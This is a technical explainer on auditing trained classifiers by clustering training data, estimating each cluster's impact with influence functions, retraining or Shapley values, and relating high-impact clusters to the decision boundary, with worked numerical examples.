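# Auditing trained models by scoring clusters of training data and inspecting decision boundaries

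## What the audit asks and the ideas it rests on

Much of a machine-learning model's behaviour, including its mistakes, comes from the examples used to train it. Training data attribution is the work of tracing a behaviour back to its sources in that data, and a cluster audit is one form of it. The auditor divides the training data into groups of related examples (clusters), measures or estimates how much each cluster affects a chosen behaviour, and checks where the clusters with the largest effect lie relative to the model's decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches from one class to another.

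The auditor asks which parts of the training data produce a given behaviour, and whether the model is fragile there, so that a slight change to an input or to the data would change its answer. A hospital's model might depend heavily on one clinic's records and still give stable answers for that clinic's patients. It might also give unstable answers for a group of patients without any one cluster of training data being responsible. The auditor therefore needs both to score the clusters and to locate the decision boundary.

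To measure a change in the model's behaviour, the auditor has to express that behaviour as a number, called the target. The target could be the model's loss on one test example or its error rate on a group of examples. A cluster's impact is the change in the target when the auditor removes or reweights the cluster and retrains the model.

A copyright holder usually wants to know whether a company trained its model on a particular document. Membership inference tests look for traces of the document in the model's outputs, usually without access to the training data. A cluster auditor, by contrast, has the data, knows which examples the developers used, and asks what difference they made. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* that these two questions can have different answers, because an article's content can shape a model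 that was never trained on that exact article. They fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on news articles and set a standard membership test to raise false alarms on 1% of articles outside the training set. When the training set held a near-copy of an article, such as a syndicated version, but not the article itself, the test wrongly counted the article as a member in 99.7% of cases.

### The classifier and its decision boundary

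A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and assigns it to one of several classes. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, or weights, and are collectively written as θ.

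Training means adjusting θ until the loss is small. For a single example, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe its curvature, or how the slopes change as the parameters change.

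The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. An example's margin is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. Suppose a model gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck. The margin is 2 if the picture shows a cat and −2 if it shows a dog. A negative margin means the model misclassified the example.

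Boundary distance is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary, measured with a stated metric in the space of either the raw inputs or a network's internal representations of them. The size of the margin is proportional to this distance in a linear model with two classes, but not necessarily in a neural network, where an input with a large margin can still be close to the boundary if the logits change steeply between them.

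A plateau is a region of input or representation space where the model's output barely changes. Whether a region counts as a plateau depends on which output the auditor measures, because the probabilities can be nearly constant where the logits still change. With two classes, the probability of the correct class is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 increases this probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993.

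### Flat in the input, flat in the loss

Machine-learning papers also use "flat" to describe the training loss. A flat minimum is a region of parameter space where the loss barely rises as the parameters change, with the data held fixed. This differs from a plateau, where the input changes and the parameters are held fixed. Neither kind of flatness implies the other.

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives the usual reason. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. One can rescale the weights of such a network to change the curvature of the loss at will without changing any output.

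A network with a single unit shows this. Its output is a·max(0, b·x), and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the correct value. With a = 1 and b = 1, the curvature of the loss at the input x = 1 is 1 in the directions of both a and b. Changing to a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves the product ab the same, so the network computes the same function and any plateau in input space stays where it was. But the curvature at x = 1 is now 100 in the direction of b and 0.01 in the direction of a.

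*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds that such a rescaling leaves performance on new data unchanged. One way to avoid this problem is to measure sharpness from the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which do not depend on how the model is parameterized. Poschl (2025) does this in a small study, *The Curvature Rate λ*.

### Removing one example

The most direct way to find out what a training example does is to remove it, train again and compare the two models. The difference is the example's leave-one-out influence. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the method to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics. Scoring all n examples takes n + 1 training runs. Nearly every modern network needs more, because random starting weights and a random order of examples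 make two runs on the same data differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the classical definition assumes a deterministic training procedure.

Papers differ in the sign they give the score. Hammoudeh and Lowd take the loss after removal minus the loss before, so a positive score means the example was helping. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses the opposite sign. In its example, a network mistook a handwritten 4 for a 2, and training images of 2s that had contributed to the mistake received positive scores. From here on, impact and influence mean the target after removal minus the target before. When the target is a loss or an error rate, a positive number means the data helped and a negative number means they did harm.

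*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into modern machine learning. An influence function uses only the trained model to estimate the effect of removing training data, so the model doesn't have to be retrained.

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. At a minimum every slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient. Removing an example z means subtracting its share of the average, so the new parameters minimise

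R(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. (Dividing by n and not by n − 1 does not move the minimum.) Call the new parameters θ̂ + Δ. The slopes are zero there as well:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) − (1/n) ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

When n is large Δ is small, and one can replace each gradient by its value at θ̂ plus the curvature times the step. The first term then becomes HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂. The second becomes g/n, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂, plus a remainder of the order of Δ/n, which is small enough to drop. That leaves HΔ ≈ g/n, or

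Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g.

A target f changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters. The influence estimate for a single example is therefore

f(θ̂ + Δ) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Here g measures the removed example's pull on the parameters, and ∇f measures the target's sensitivity to them. H⁻¹ adjusts the parameter step for the curvature of the loss on the rest of the data. Where the loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so the step is short. Along flat directions the step is long, as Cui (2026) also notes in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*. A flat loss therefore tends to raise an example's influence. This flatness is in parameter space, and an auditor who mistook it for a plateau in input space would misread the formula.

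A small example that can be checked by hand shows that the estimate is useful but rough. The model is a single number fitted to the values 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 by minimising half the squared difference. The best fit is the mean, 5. H is 1, and the gradient for the value 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, so the formula predicts that removing this value shifts the fit by −1. The true new mean is 3.75, a shift of −1.25. For the loss on a test value of 4, the formula predicts a change of −1, but the actual change is −0.47, from 0.50 to 0.03. The estimate has the right sign, since including the value 10 did increase the test loss. But its size is about twice the true change, and a fall of 1 is impossible because a squared loss cannot be negative.

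The error comes from two linear approximations, one for the parameters and one for the target. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction. With 5,000 values instead of five, the relative error in the predicted shift of the mean would be one part in 5,000.

Koh and Liang compared the estimate with actual retraining on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a logistic regression with 55,000 training examples, they removed the 500 examples with the largest estimates one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in a test loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. That test was somewhat milder because they continued training from the existing weights rather than from scratch.

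The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward there in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and that the standard repairs to the Hessian shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. The target must also vary smoothly with the parameters. An error rate jumps when a prediction switches between right and wrong, so an auditor has to replace it with something like the average loss to use the formula.

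### The logistic loss at four margins

For logistic regression with two classes, the gradient and Hessian in the formula are simple. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the model's score be θᵀx. The margin is then m = yθᵀx, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient for one example is −σ(−m)·y·x, and the example contributes σ(m)σ(−m)·xxᵀ to the sum that makes up the Hessian. In both expressions, the size of the factor multiplying x or xxᵀ depends only on the margin.

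| Margin m | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Gradient factor σ(−m) | Curvature factor σ(m)σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (misclassified) | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The loss's gradient factor is largest for misclassified and borderline examples. Compared with its value on the boundary, it is about 1/28 as large at margin 4 and nearly twice as large at margin −2. The curvature factor instead peaks on the boundary and is the same at margins 2 and −2. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) concludes that points near the boundary do most to determine its position, because a small shift of the boundary changes their classification.

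Besides these factors, an example's influence depends on the input itself, the target and, through H⁻¹, all the other training data. Cui's analysis of linear models does suggest that the average influence of single examples falls with distance from the boundary, but it doesn't cover clusters.

Koh and Liang tested what each part of the formula contributes by removing parts of it, using a logistic regression that classified digits as 1s or 7s. Without the gradient factor, the formula gave a large influence to many training images whose full score was close to zero. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful because pixel values are never negative, although many of these images were actually harmful.

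### Why single examples are not enough

Single-example scores can work very well. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the learned weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a child. It was clear from the influence scores. For one misclassified child, the 4 remaining training children each had a score 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as that of the next most influential patient. The scores were negative for the 3 readmitted children and positive for the fourth.

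There were few of those children, and the model had hardly any other evidence about children. Scores of this kind become much less reliable when examples repeat one another. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that for many models, removing one of two duplicates changes nothing, while removing both changes the model a good deal. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the k training examples most similar to the input. If the training set holds k + l identical examples, an auditor can delete l of them without changing any prediction.

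In logistic regression the same thing happens gradually. Suppose w is the weight on a rare feature that only two training examples have. The two examples are identical, with label +1 and no other features. Training minimises the sum of their losses plus a penalty of 0.05w², which keeps the weight from growing without limit. The target is the loss on a new example of the same kind.

| Copies left in training | Fitted weight w | Loss on the new example | Impact of the removal |
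|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.112 | none |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.178 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.581 |

Removing either copy alone raises the loss by 0.066, so the two separate impacts add up to 0.132. Removing both raises it by 0.581, more than four times as much. The difference of 0.449 is the interaction, which is a group's joint impact minus the sum of its members' separate impacts. In this case the influence function underestimates the joint impact even more, because it gives 0.039 for each copy and the usual estimate for a group adds these numbers, for a total of 0.078.

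Real near-duplicates have a similar effect in image classifiers. Liu and colleagues trained many models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared a model's margin on a picture when that picture was in the training data and when it was not. The gap was normally 1.34 standard deviations. It shrank to 0.10 when the training data contained near-duplicates of the picture, and to 0.04 when it contained exact copies. They measured a picture's effect on the model's answer to that same picture, so their results do not directly give its effect on other test examples.

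They also found that the substitution depends on the task. They trained the language model GPT-2 once to classify a set of texts and once to predict the next word in them, with paraphrases of each text included in the training data. A test for the exact text did little better than guessing after training for classification, but succeeded every time after training for next-word prediction. An auditor of language models therefore cannot assume that near-copies make one another redundant.

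Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of a coherent group is generally larger than the sum of its members' effects, as with the two copies. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a sum near zero may come from members that all have little effect, or from members with strong but opposite effects that cancel.

These are reasons to score groups as units, but nobody can score every possible group. A training set of only 50 examples already has more than a thousand trillion subsets. Brandsæter and Glad therefore propose to fix the subsets in advance and to score only those, and a cluster audit does the same. The auditor's work then runs as follows:

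1. Choose the behaviour to explain and express it as a target.
2. Divide the training data into clusters.
3. Score each cluster's impact on the target, by retraining without it or by an estimate.
4. Locate the high-scoring clusters: near the decision boundary, or on a plateau.
5. Interpret score and location together, as a hypothesis about a weakness in the model.
6. Confirm the hypothesis by changing the data, retraining, and testing on fresh examples.

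## Dividing the training data into clusters

An audit can only identify clusters that the auditor has formed. If one annotator's mistakes are scattered across twenty clusters, each cluster's impact may be small even when the mistakes together do a lot of harm. The usual ways of forming clusters differ in what they group examples by, how much work they take, and which questions they suit.

### What the members have in common

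The easiest clusters to form are known groups, because training data often comes with a recorded source, hospital, date or annotator. Members of a group share an origin but may have little else in common. One hospital's scans, for example, will include both healthy and sick patients. Known groups suit questions about responsibility and repair, such as whether to drop a supplier or recheck an annotator's work. They can't separate causes that always occur together. If one annotator labelled all of a hospital's records and nothing else, the scores can't be used to tell whether the annotator or the hospital caused a problem.

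Records of origin also contain errors. *GUDA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing the output of image generators to groups of training images, tests how much such errors matter. It uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as groups and moves 250 of the 5,000 images in each class to other groups. All the methods compared then identify the right group less often, by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, and their ranking stays much the same. The paper determines the right group by retraining without each of the altered groups, so the test shows that estimates can still track the impact of a slightly mixed group, but not that this group has the same impact as the clean one.

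When nobody has recorded useful groups, the auditor can cluster examples by the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes from each input on the way to its answer. This requires running every example through the model once and then clustering the results. Examples in a cluster have similar content, as the model encodes it, so these clusters are suited to finding what kind of content drives the target. The clusters depend on which model produces the representations. If the audited model ignores a difference between two scanners, clustering its representations may group their images together, while using another model might separate them.

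A third option is to cluster the loss gradients. Examples in the same cluster push the parameters in similar directions, so removing any one of them should have a similar effect. Gradient clusters suit an auditor who wants each score to describe a coherent group, but they need more computation and storage, because every example needs its own gradient and a full gradient has one entry per parameter. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, so storing full gradients for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 2.2 terabytes. The auditor can compress the gradients with a random projection or take the gradient with respect to the last representation, which has only 512 numbers in this network.

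Finally, the auditor can group examples that share an interpretable feature, such as photographs with snow. Somebody has to label the feature, by hand or with another model. For language models, a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, can suggest candidates. Feature groups are useful for testing a suspicion, such as that a model recognises wolves by the snow around them. But the groups overlap, so removing the snow photographs also removes most of the wolf photographs, and the auditor would have to compare the result with that of removing an equal number of wolf photographs without snow.

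### k-means on representations and on gradients

The standard algorithm for forming clusters is k-means. It takes a list of numbers for each example and the number of clusters, k, which the auditor chooses.

1. Pick k points as starting centres, usually at random.
2. Assign each example to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

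No round can increase the total squared distance between the examples and their centres, so the algorithm eventually stops. The final clusters can depend on the starting centres.

Suppose a model represents each picture by a single number h and gives "dog" the probability p = σ(wh), with the weight w equal to 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, where y is 1 for a picture labelled dog and 0 for one labelled cat.

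| Picture | Representation h | Label | Probability of dog | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | dog | 0.731 | −0.269 |
| B | 1.2 | dog | 0.769 | −0.278 |
| C | 1.3 | cat | 0.786 | 1.022 |
| D | 4.0 | dog | 0.982 | −0.072 |
| E | 4.2 | dog | 0.985 | −0.062 |
| F | 4.4 | dog | 0.988 | −0.053 |

This example clusters the pictures by their representations, with k = 2 and A and B as the starting centres. In the first round, A is alone in its cluster and the other five pictures are in B's, whose centre moves to 3.02. B and C are now closer to A's centre, which is still at 1.0, so they join A's cluster. The centres move to 1.17 and 4.2, and nothing changes after that. The final clusters are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}.

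Running the same steps on the gradients, again starting from A and B, puts C in one cluster and the other five pictures in another. C looks almost the same as B, but its label is different, so it moves the weight in the opposite direction. The five dogs share a cluster because their gradients are all small or moderate, even though D, E and F have quite different representations from A and B.

The same conflict arises in larger models. For a network with several classes, let **p** be the list of predicted probabilities and **y** the list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is **p** − **y**. If the last layer is linear, the gradient with respect to its weights is (**p** − **y**)**h**ᵀ, where **h** is the representation that goes into it. Now take two examples with the same representation, one labelled a and the other b. Their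 predicted probabilities are the same too, and the inner product of their gradients has the sign of

|**p**|² − p_a − p_b.

With two classes this equals −2·p_a·p_b, which is always negative, and the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With more classes it can be positive, which means the gradients partly agree. For example, if the model gives a picture probability 0.9 for truck and 0.05 each for cat and dog, the expression for the labels cat and dog is 0.815 − 0.1 = 0.715, because either label mainly pushes the model away from truck.

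### Scoring groups directly

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares several groupings and measures how much time they save. Its framework accepts any division of the training data into non-overlapping groups, and any target computable from the model's parameters, including the accuracy or fairness of the whole model. With n training examples divided into k groups, leave-one-out scoring takes k + 1 training runs instead of n + 1.

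Clustering also reduces the computation needed for influence estimates. The usual estimate for a group depends on its members only through the sum of their gradients, which equals the gradient of their summed loss. Ley and colleagues therefore add up the losses in a group and compute one gradient for the total, in a single batch. With the same Hessian, this gives the same result as adding up the separate estimates, so it has the same errors and still leaves out the interaction between the group's members. The saving stops growing once groups are too large to fit into one batch. With 50,000 examples and batches of at most 500, this happens below about 100 groups.

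They formed groups of 1 to 1,024 training examples, either at random or by k-means on the raw inputs, representations or gradients. The data covered credit applications (HELOC), MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI), and the models ranged from logistic regression to the language model BERT. To compare the groupings, they deleted the 20% of training examples with the highest scores and retrained. A larger drop in accuracy meant that more of the important examples had received high scores.

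Gradient clusters did best in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, scoring gradient clusters of up to 64 examples worked about as well as scoring examples one at a time, and took a small fraction of the running time. Judged by individual scores, the top gradient cluster of 64 contained only helpful examples, while the top random groups of that size were about half helpful and half harmful.

Larger clusters did not always work as well. In another test, Ley and colleagues gave some training examples wrong labels and searched for them in the clusters with the lowest scores. The table gives the area under the detection curve, which is about 0.5 for a search in random order. The version of TracIn they used multiplies gradients without correcting for curvature. Fisher and LiSSA are two ways to approximate this correction, H⁻¹.

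| Data and estimator | Single examples | Clusters of 64 | Clusters of 256 | Running time, single examples to clusters of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 558 s to 24 s |
| CIFAR-10, LiSSA | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 835 s to 447 s |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.529 | 208 s to 6 s |
| QNLI, Fisher | 0.667 | 0.605 | 0.508 | 2,207 s to 135 s |

Clusters of 256 worked slightly better than single examples on CIFAR-10, but hardly better than a random search on MNIST and QNLI. Clustering sped up LiSSA much less because LiSSA still has to do most of its Hessian computation. Ley and colleagues don't say whether the running times include the time spent clustering.

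They also deleted the lowest-scoring examples to see how much data a model can do without. With 75% of the QNLI data deleted, BERT reached 83.3% accuracy when TracIn scored clusters of 1,024 examples, but only 46.4%, no better than guessing, when it scored single examples. They give no figure for deleting the same amount at random, so the cluster scores may have identified expendable data, or deleting by cluster score may only have done less damage than deleting by single-example score. None of these tests compares a cluster's score with the impact of removing that cluster, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

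They formed their gradient clusters using the gradient with respect to the activations just before the classification layer. If that layer is linear with weights W, this gradient is Wᵀ(**p** − **y**), which depends on an example only through its label and its predicted probabilities. Two pictures of dogs that the model classifies as dogs with 98% confidence can therefore land in the same cluster however different they look. Because these clusters group the data largely by label and margin, an auditor who finds that the high-scoring clusters have small margins is seeing partly a result of how the clusters were formed.

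### Do examples that act together also look alike?

Fouilhé (2023), in *Influence functions for global explainability of deep neural networks*, compared groups based on influence with clusters of representations. This is a student's internship report from IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute, and has not been peer reviewed. To find "functioning groups", meaning training examples with a similar effect on training, Fouilhé started from one example and repeatedly added the one with the largest estimated influence on the group so far.

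The method worked on a toy problem in two dimensions, where one class consisted of two separate clouds of points. Starting from the middle of one cloud, it added every point in that cloud before adding any from the other. On CIFAR-10, the results varied with the network and its random starting weights. A small convolutional network produced groups that looked coherent, but the groups from larger networks were harder to recognise.

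Fouilhé then took a picture of a car that has near-duplicates in the training set. Its nearest neighbours in representation space included these near-duplicates, but his influence method did not find them. He concluded that functioning groups do not necessarily match the clusters in representation space. The evidence is thin because he shows this for only one picture, which he describes as cherry-picked.

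The search may have failed because, in the influence formula, an example's influence grows with the size of its gradient. A near-duplicate that the model already classifies well has a very small gradient, so a search for the largest influence will miss it even if its gradient points in the same direction as the original's. Scaling the gradients to the same length and then clustering them by direction would be a fairer test of whether near-duplicates affect the model in the same way.

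### What developers want from a group

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked potential users what they would do with such scores. They interviewed ten people who work with machine learning outside academia, six of them developers. None had heard of training data attribution. The developers spent much of their time finding faults in data, and one wanted to see examples at the decision boundary as well as examples on which the model was very confident.

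In a second study, 31 people with experience building models used a mock debugging tool. It showed them an error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model, and they chose what information about the training data would help explain each error. They could ask for one to ten training examples. They chose ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose one. They commented that a group of examples gives a better overview of an error but should be small enough to inspect. They disagreed about what to do with the examples, with 38% of the choices for removing them, 39% for giving them more weight and 23% for relabelling them.

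The preference for groups is clear, but the largest group offered was ten, so the study provides little evidence about clusters of several hundred. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited some participants through their own contacts and only simulated the tool. They recommend groupings that make sense to users, such as by true or predicted class, which is a reason for auditors to show a few typical members of each cluster along with its score. In the survey, participants most often wanted to know what data the training set lacked (26 mentions). A cluster audit can't score missing data, but a small cluster with a very large impact may show where more data is needed.

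### Checking a partition before relying on it

There is no correct number of clusters. With too few, a harmful group is hidden inside a large and mostly harmless cluster. With too many, near-duplicates end up in different clusters. When the auditor removes one of these clusters, the model still learns from the near-duplicates in the others, so each cluster looks less important than it is. The impact of a small cluster is also hard to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

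The auditor should therefore repeat the clustering with several random seeds and several values of k, such as half and double the first choice. The adjusted Rand index is a common measure of agreement between two partitions. It counts the pairs of examples that both partitions put in the same cluster and corrects for the number expected by chance, so 1 means identical partitions and 0 means chance agreement.

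In the example with six pictures, the representation clusters contain 6 of the 15 possible pairs and the gradient clusters contain 10. By chance, they would share 6 × 10 / 15 = 4 pairs. They do share 4 (A with B, and the three pairs among D, E and F), so the index is 0. The two partitions agree no more than chance would predict, although both come from the same model and the same pictures.

A low index isn't always a problem. Doubling k can lower it by splitting every cluster in two, which doesn't contradict any finding. It is more informative to check whether the top-scoring cluster keeps most of its members from one partition to the next.

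Within a single partition, the auditor needs to consider each cluster's mix of labels and its size. A cluster of similar pictures with mixed labels may contain annotation errors or real borderline cases, and its members may affect the model in opposite ways. Large clusters tend to have large impacts. On Fouilhé's toy problem, influence scores grew with the number of points, regardless of how he chose the points. The auditor can account for this by comparing each cluster with random groups of the same size.

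In later work, Choi and colleagues measure the disagreement inside a cluster as half the variance of its members' influence scores on the chosen target. In the six-picture example, using the gradients as the scores gives 0.19 for the cluster A, B, C and 0.00003 for the cluster D, E, F. Choi and colleagues found that groups with more disagreement tended to have less accurate influence estimates, though they judged accuracy against a numerical approximation of the effect of removal, not against full retraining. They also divide a group into parts by clustering its members' gradients, and the parts' estimates add up to the estimate for the whole group. An auditor can use the disagreement measure to decide which clusters to split, and then split them by this method.

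### Partitions chosen after seeing the scores

Splitting a cluster because its members' scores disagree means using the scores to draw the clusters, which can give a cluster a high score even when its examples have no effect on the target. For example, if 1,000 training examples all have no effect, their influence estimates might be pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A cluster of 50 that the auditor fixed in advance will then have a total score of around 0, give or take 7. If the auditor instead forms a cluster from the 50 examples with the highest scores, their total will be about 103, which is more than 14 standard deviations above zero purely because of the selection. Fouilhé's method of growing a group by adding the most influential example inflates scores in the same way, so a high score for such a group is not evidence that the group matters.

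Trying many partitions raises the risk of a false finding. Suppose the auditor reports only scores so extreme that chance would produce them once in a thousand clusters. With one partition into 20 clusters, the risk of a false finding is about 2%. With 50 partitions, made by varying the number of clusters k and the random seed, there are about 1,000 clusters, and the risk rises to about 63% if their scores are independent. In practice the partitions overlap, so the risk is somewhat lower. Varying k and the seed is good practice if the auditor reports how often a finding recurs. It is bad practice if the auditor reports only the partition with the most impressive cluster, or the one whose high-scoring clusters happen to lie closest to the decision boundary.

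The simplest protection is to write down the representation, the value of k and the splitting rule before computing any scores. If the partition must depend on scores, the auditor can divide the test examples that define the target into two halves, draw the clusters using one half and score them on the other. Scores from both halves still reflect the random quirks of the same trained model, so the final scores should come from models trained with new seeds.

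## Measuring a cluster's impact by retraining

The most direct way to measure a cluster's impact is leave-cluster-out retraining, in which the auditor removes the whole cluster and retrains the model. This method makes no assumptions about the shape of the loss and works for any model and any target, including an error rate. Its main difficulties are that training runs differ randomly and that another cluster can make up for the one removed.

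### Telling impact from seed noise

To average out the random differences, the auditor trains several models with the cluster and several without it, each with its own random seed, and compares the averages. If the target has a standard deviation of σ across seeds and each condition has s runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/s). An impact of size d therefore reaches two standard errors when s = 8σ²/d². For example, if the error rate on a test group has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, detecting an impact of 1 point takes 8 runs in each condition, and detecting half a point takes 32. Every comparison uses the same runs on the full data, so K clusters need (K + 1)s runs, or 210 for 20 clusters and 10 seeds.

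It helps to measure something smoother than whether the model is right or wrong. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) preferred the margin, partly because a right-or-wrong score discards information about the model's confidence. They still averaged the margin over 100 models to get a reliable value for a given training set.

A cluster's average impact across retrained models describes the training procedure, but the auditor usually has to explain one model. If that model misclassifies 40% of a test group and ten new models trained on the same data misclassify about 10%, much of the weakness comes from the random seed, and no cluster's average impact will explain that part. The auditor should therefore first check that the behaviour recurs after retraining on the full data.

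The auditor also has to decide whether to retune settings such as the learning rate. Brandsæter and Glad retune them for every run. Keeping the settings fixed takes less compute and isolates the effect of the data, but it may exaggerate the damage if the old settings don't suit the smaller dataset.

### Removing or replacing the cluster

Removing a cluster makes the training set smaller and usually changes the mix of classes. If the developers train for a fixed number of passes through the data, the model also gets fewer updates. These side effects can cause part of the measured impact, whatever the cluster contains. To address this, developers can compare the result with that of removing random groups of the same size, or replace the cluster with other examples instead of only removing it.

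The replacement data affects what the score means. If it consists of fresh examples from the same sources as the rest of the data, the score shows whether the cluster is better or worse than ordinary data. Repeating the remaining examples keeps the number of updates constant without adding new information, but gives those examples more weight. An auditor deciding whether to drop a supplier should remove the supplier's data without replacing it, unless the developers would buy other data instead.

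Brandsæter and Glad also tried filling the gap with random values. They report that this gave similar explanations to removal in their examples, but they give no figures. Random labels are a risky filler for a classifier because wrong labels can do harm beyond the effect of removing the data. Ilyas and colleagues found that for about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, removing roughly 200 chosen training pictures was enough to make the average model misclassify the test picture. Mislabeling only 35 chosen training pictures had the same effect.

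### Redundant clusters and the Shapley value

Suppose a training set has three clusters, and the auditor has trained a classifier on every combination of them.

| Clusters used in training | Accuracy above chance, in points |
|---|---|
| A | 30 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 40 |
| A, B and C | 40 |

Clusters A and B are redundant. Including either one lowers the error rate by 30 points, and adding the other then changes nothing. Removing both raises the error rate by 30 points, but leave-cluster-out retraining removes one cluster at a time, so it gives A and B each an impact of 0. It gives C an impact of 10, which makes C look like the only cluster that matters.

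Brandsæter and Glad deal with redundancy by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players. The clusters are the players, and the payout is the prediction of a model trained on the clusters present, or some other target such as its squared error. Imagine that the clusters arrive one at a time and the auditor retrains the model after each arrival. A cluster's Shapley value is the change at its arrival, averaged over all possible orders:

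φₖ = (1/K!) Σ_O [v(P ∪ {k}) − v(P)].

Here O runs over the K! orders of the K clusters, P is the set of clusters before cluster k in O, and v(P) is the target for a model trained on P. When v is accuracy above chance, the three clusters contribute as follows.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 10 |
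| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The Shapley values add up to 40, the gain of the full model, whereas the leave-cluster-out scores add up to only 10. Removing A alone would not reduce performance, even though its Shapley value is 15. An auditor can use the leave-cluster-out score to see what would happen if the developers dropped one cluster from their current data, and the Shapley value to see how much of the model's performance to credit to each cluster.

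The two scores are most useful when compared. A leave-cluster-out score near zero and a large Shapley value suggest that another cluster contains the same information. A leave-cluster-out score larger than the Shapley value suggests that clusters depend on each other. For example, if two clusters together add 30 points but neither adds anything alone, removing either one loses all 30 points, while each has a Shapley value of only 15.

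Shapley values also depend on how the data is divided into clusters. If the data had a third cluster equivalent to A and B, the three would share the 30 points and get 10 each, no more than C. An auditor who suspects redundancy should therefore merge the similar clusters and measure the impact of removing them together.

### What subset Shapley values revealed in small experiments

Exact Shapley values require training a model on every combination of clusters, which for 20 clusters means more than a million models. Brandsæter and Glad instead average over M random orders of adding the clusters. They tested this on a toy problem with three subsets and a model that predicts the response of the nearest training example. The exact values were −0.396, 0.229 and 0.292, and 250 random orders gave −0.432, 0.229 and 0.308.

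In that toy problem the first subset is nearest to the test point, so removing the second or third from the full data does not change the prediction. They still get positive values, because the calculation assumes a prediction of 0 when there are no data, and either subset raises the prediction when it is added first. An auditor who uses a prediction as the payout has to choose this starting value carefully. Brandsæter and Glad suggest the average response as an alternative to 0.

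In a simulation of biased models, a bank decided the size of a loan from four characteristics of the customer. The customers came from three countries, with 100 training and 100 test cases each. The model predicted a customer's loan by averaging the loans of the 10 nearest neighbours, and was not given their country. When the loans were pure noise, the average Shapley value of each country's data was about zero. When the loans depended on the country but the four characteristics did not, data from country A lowered the predictions for customers from all three countries equally. When the characteristics also depended on the country, country A's data lowered the predictions much more for customers from A than for the others.

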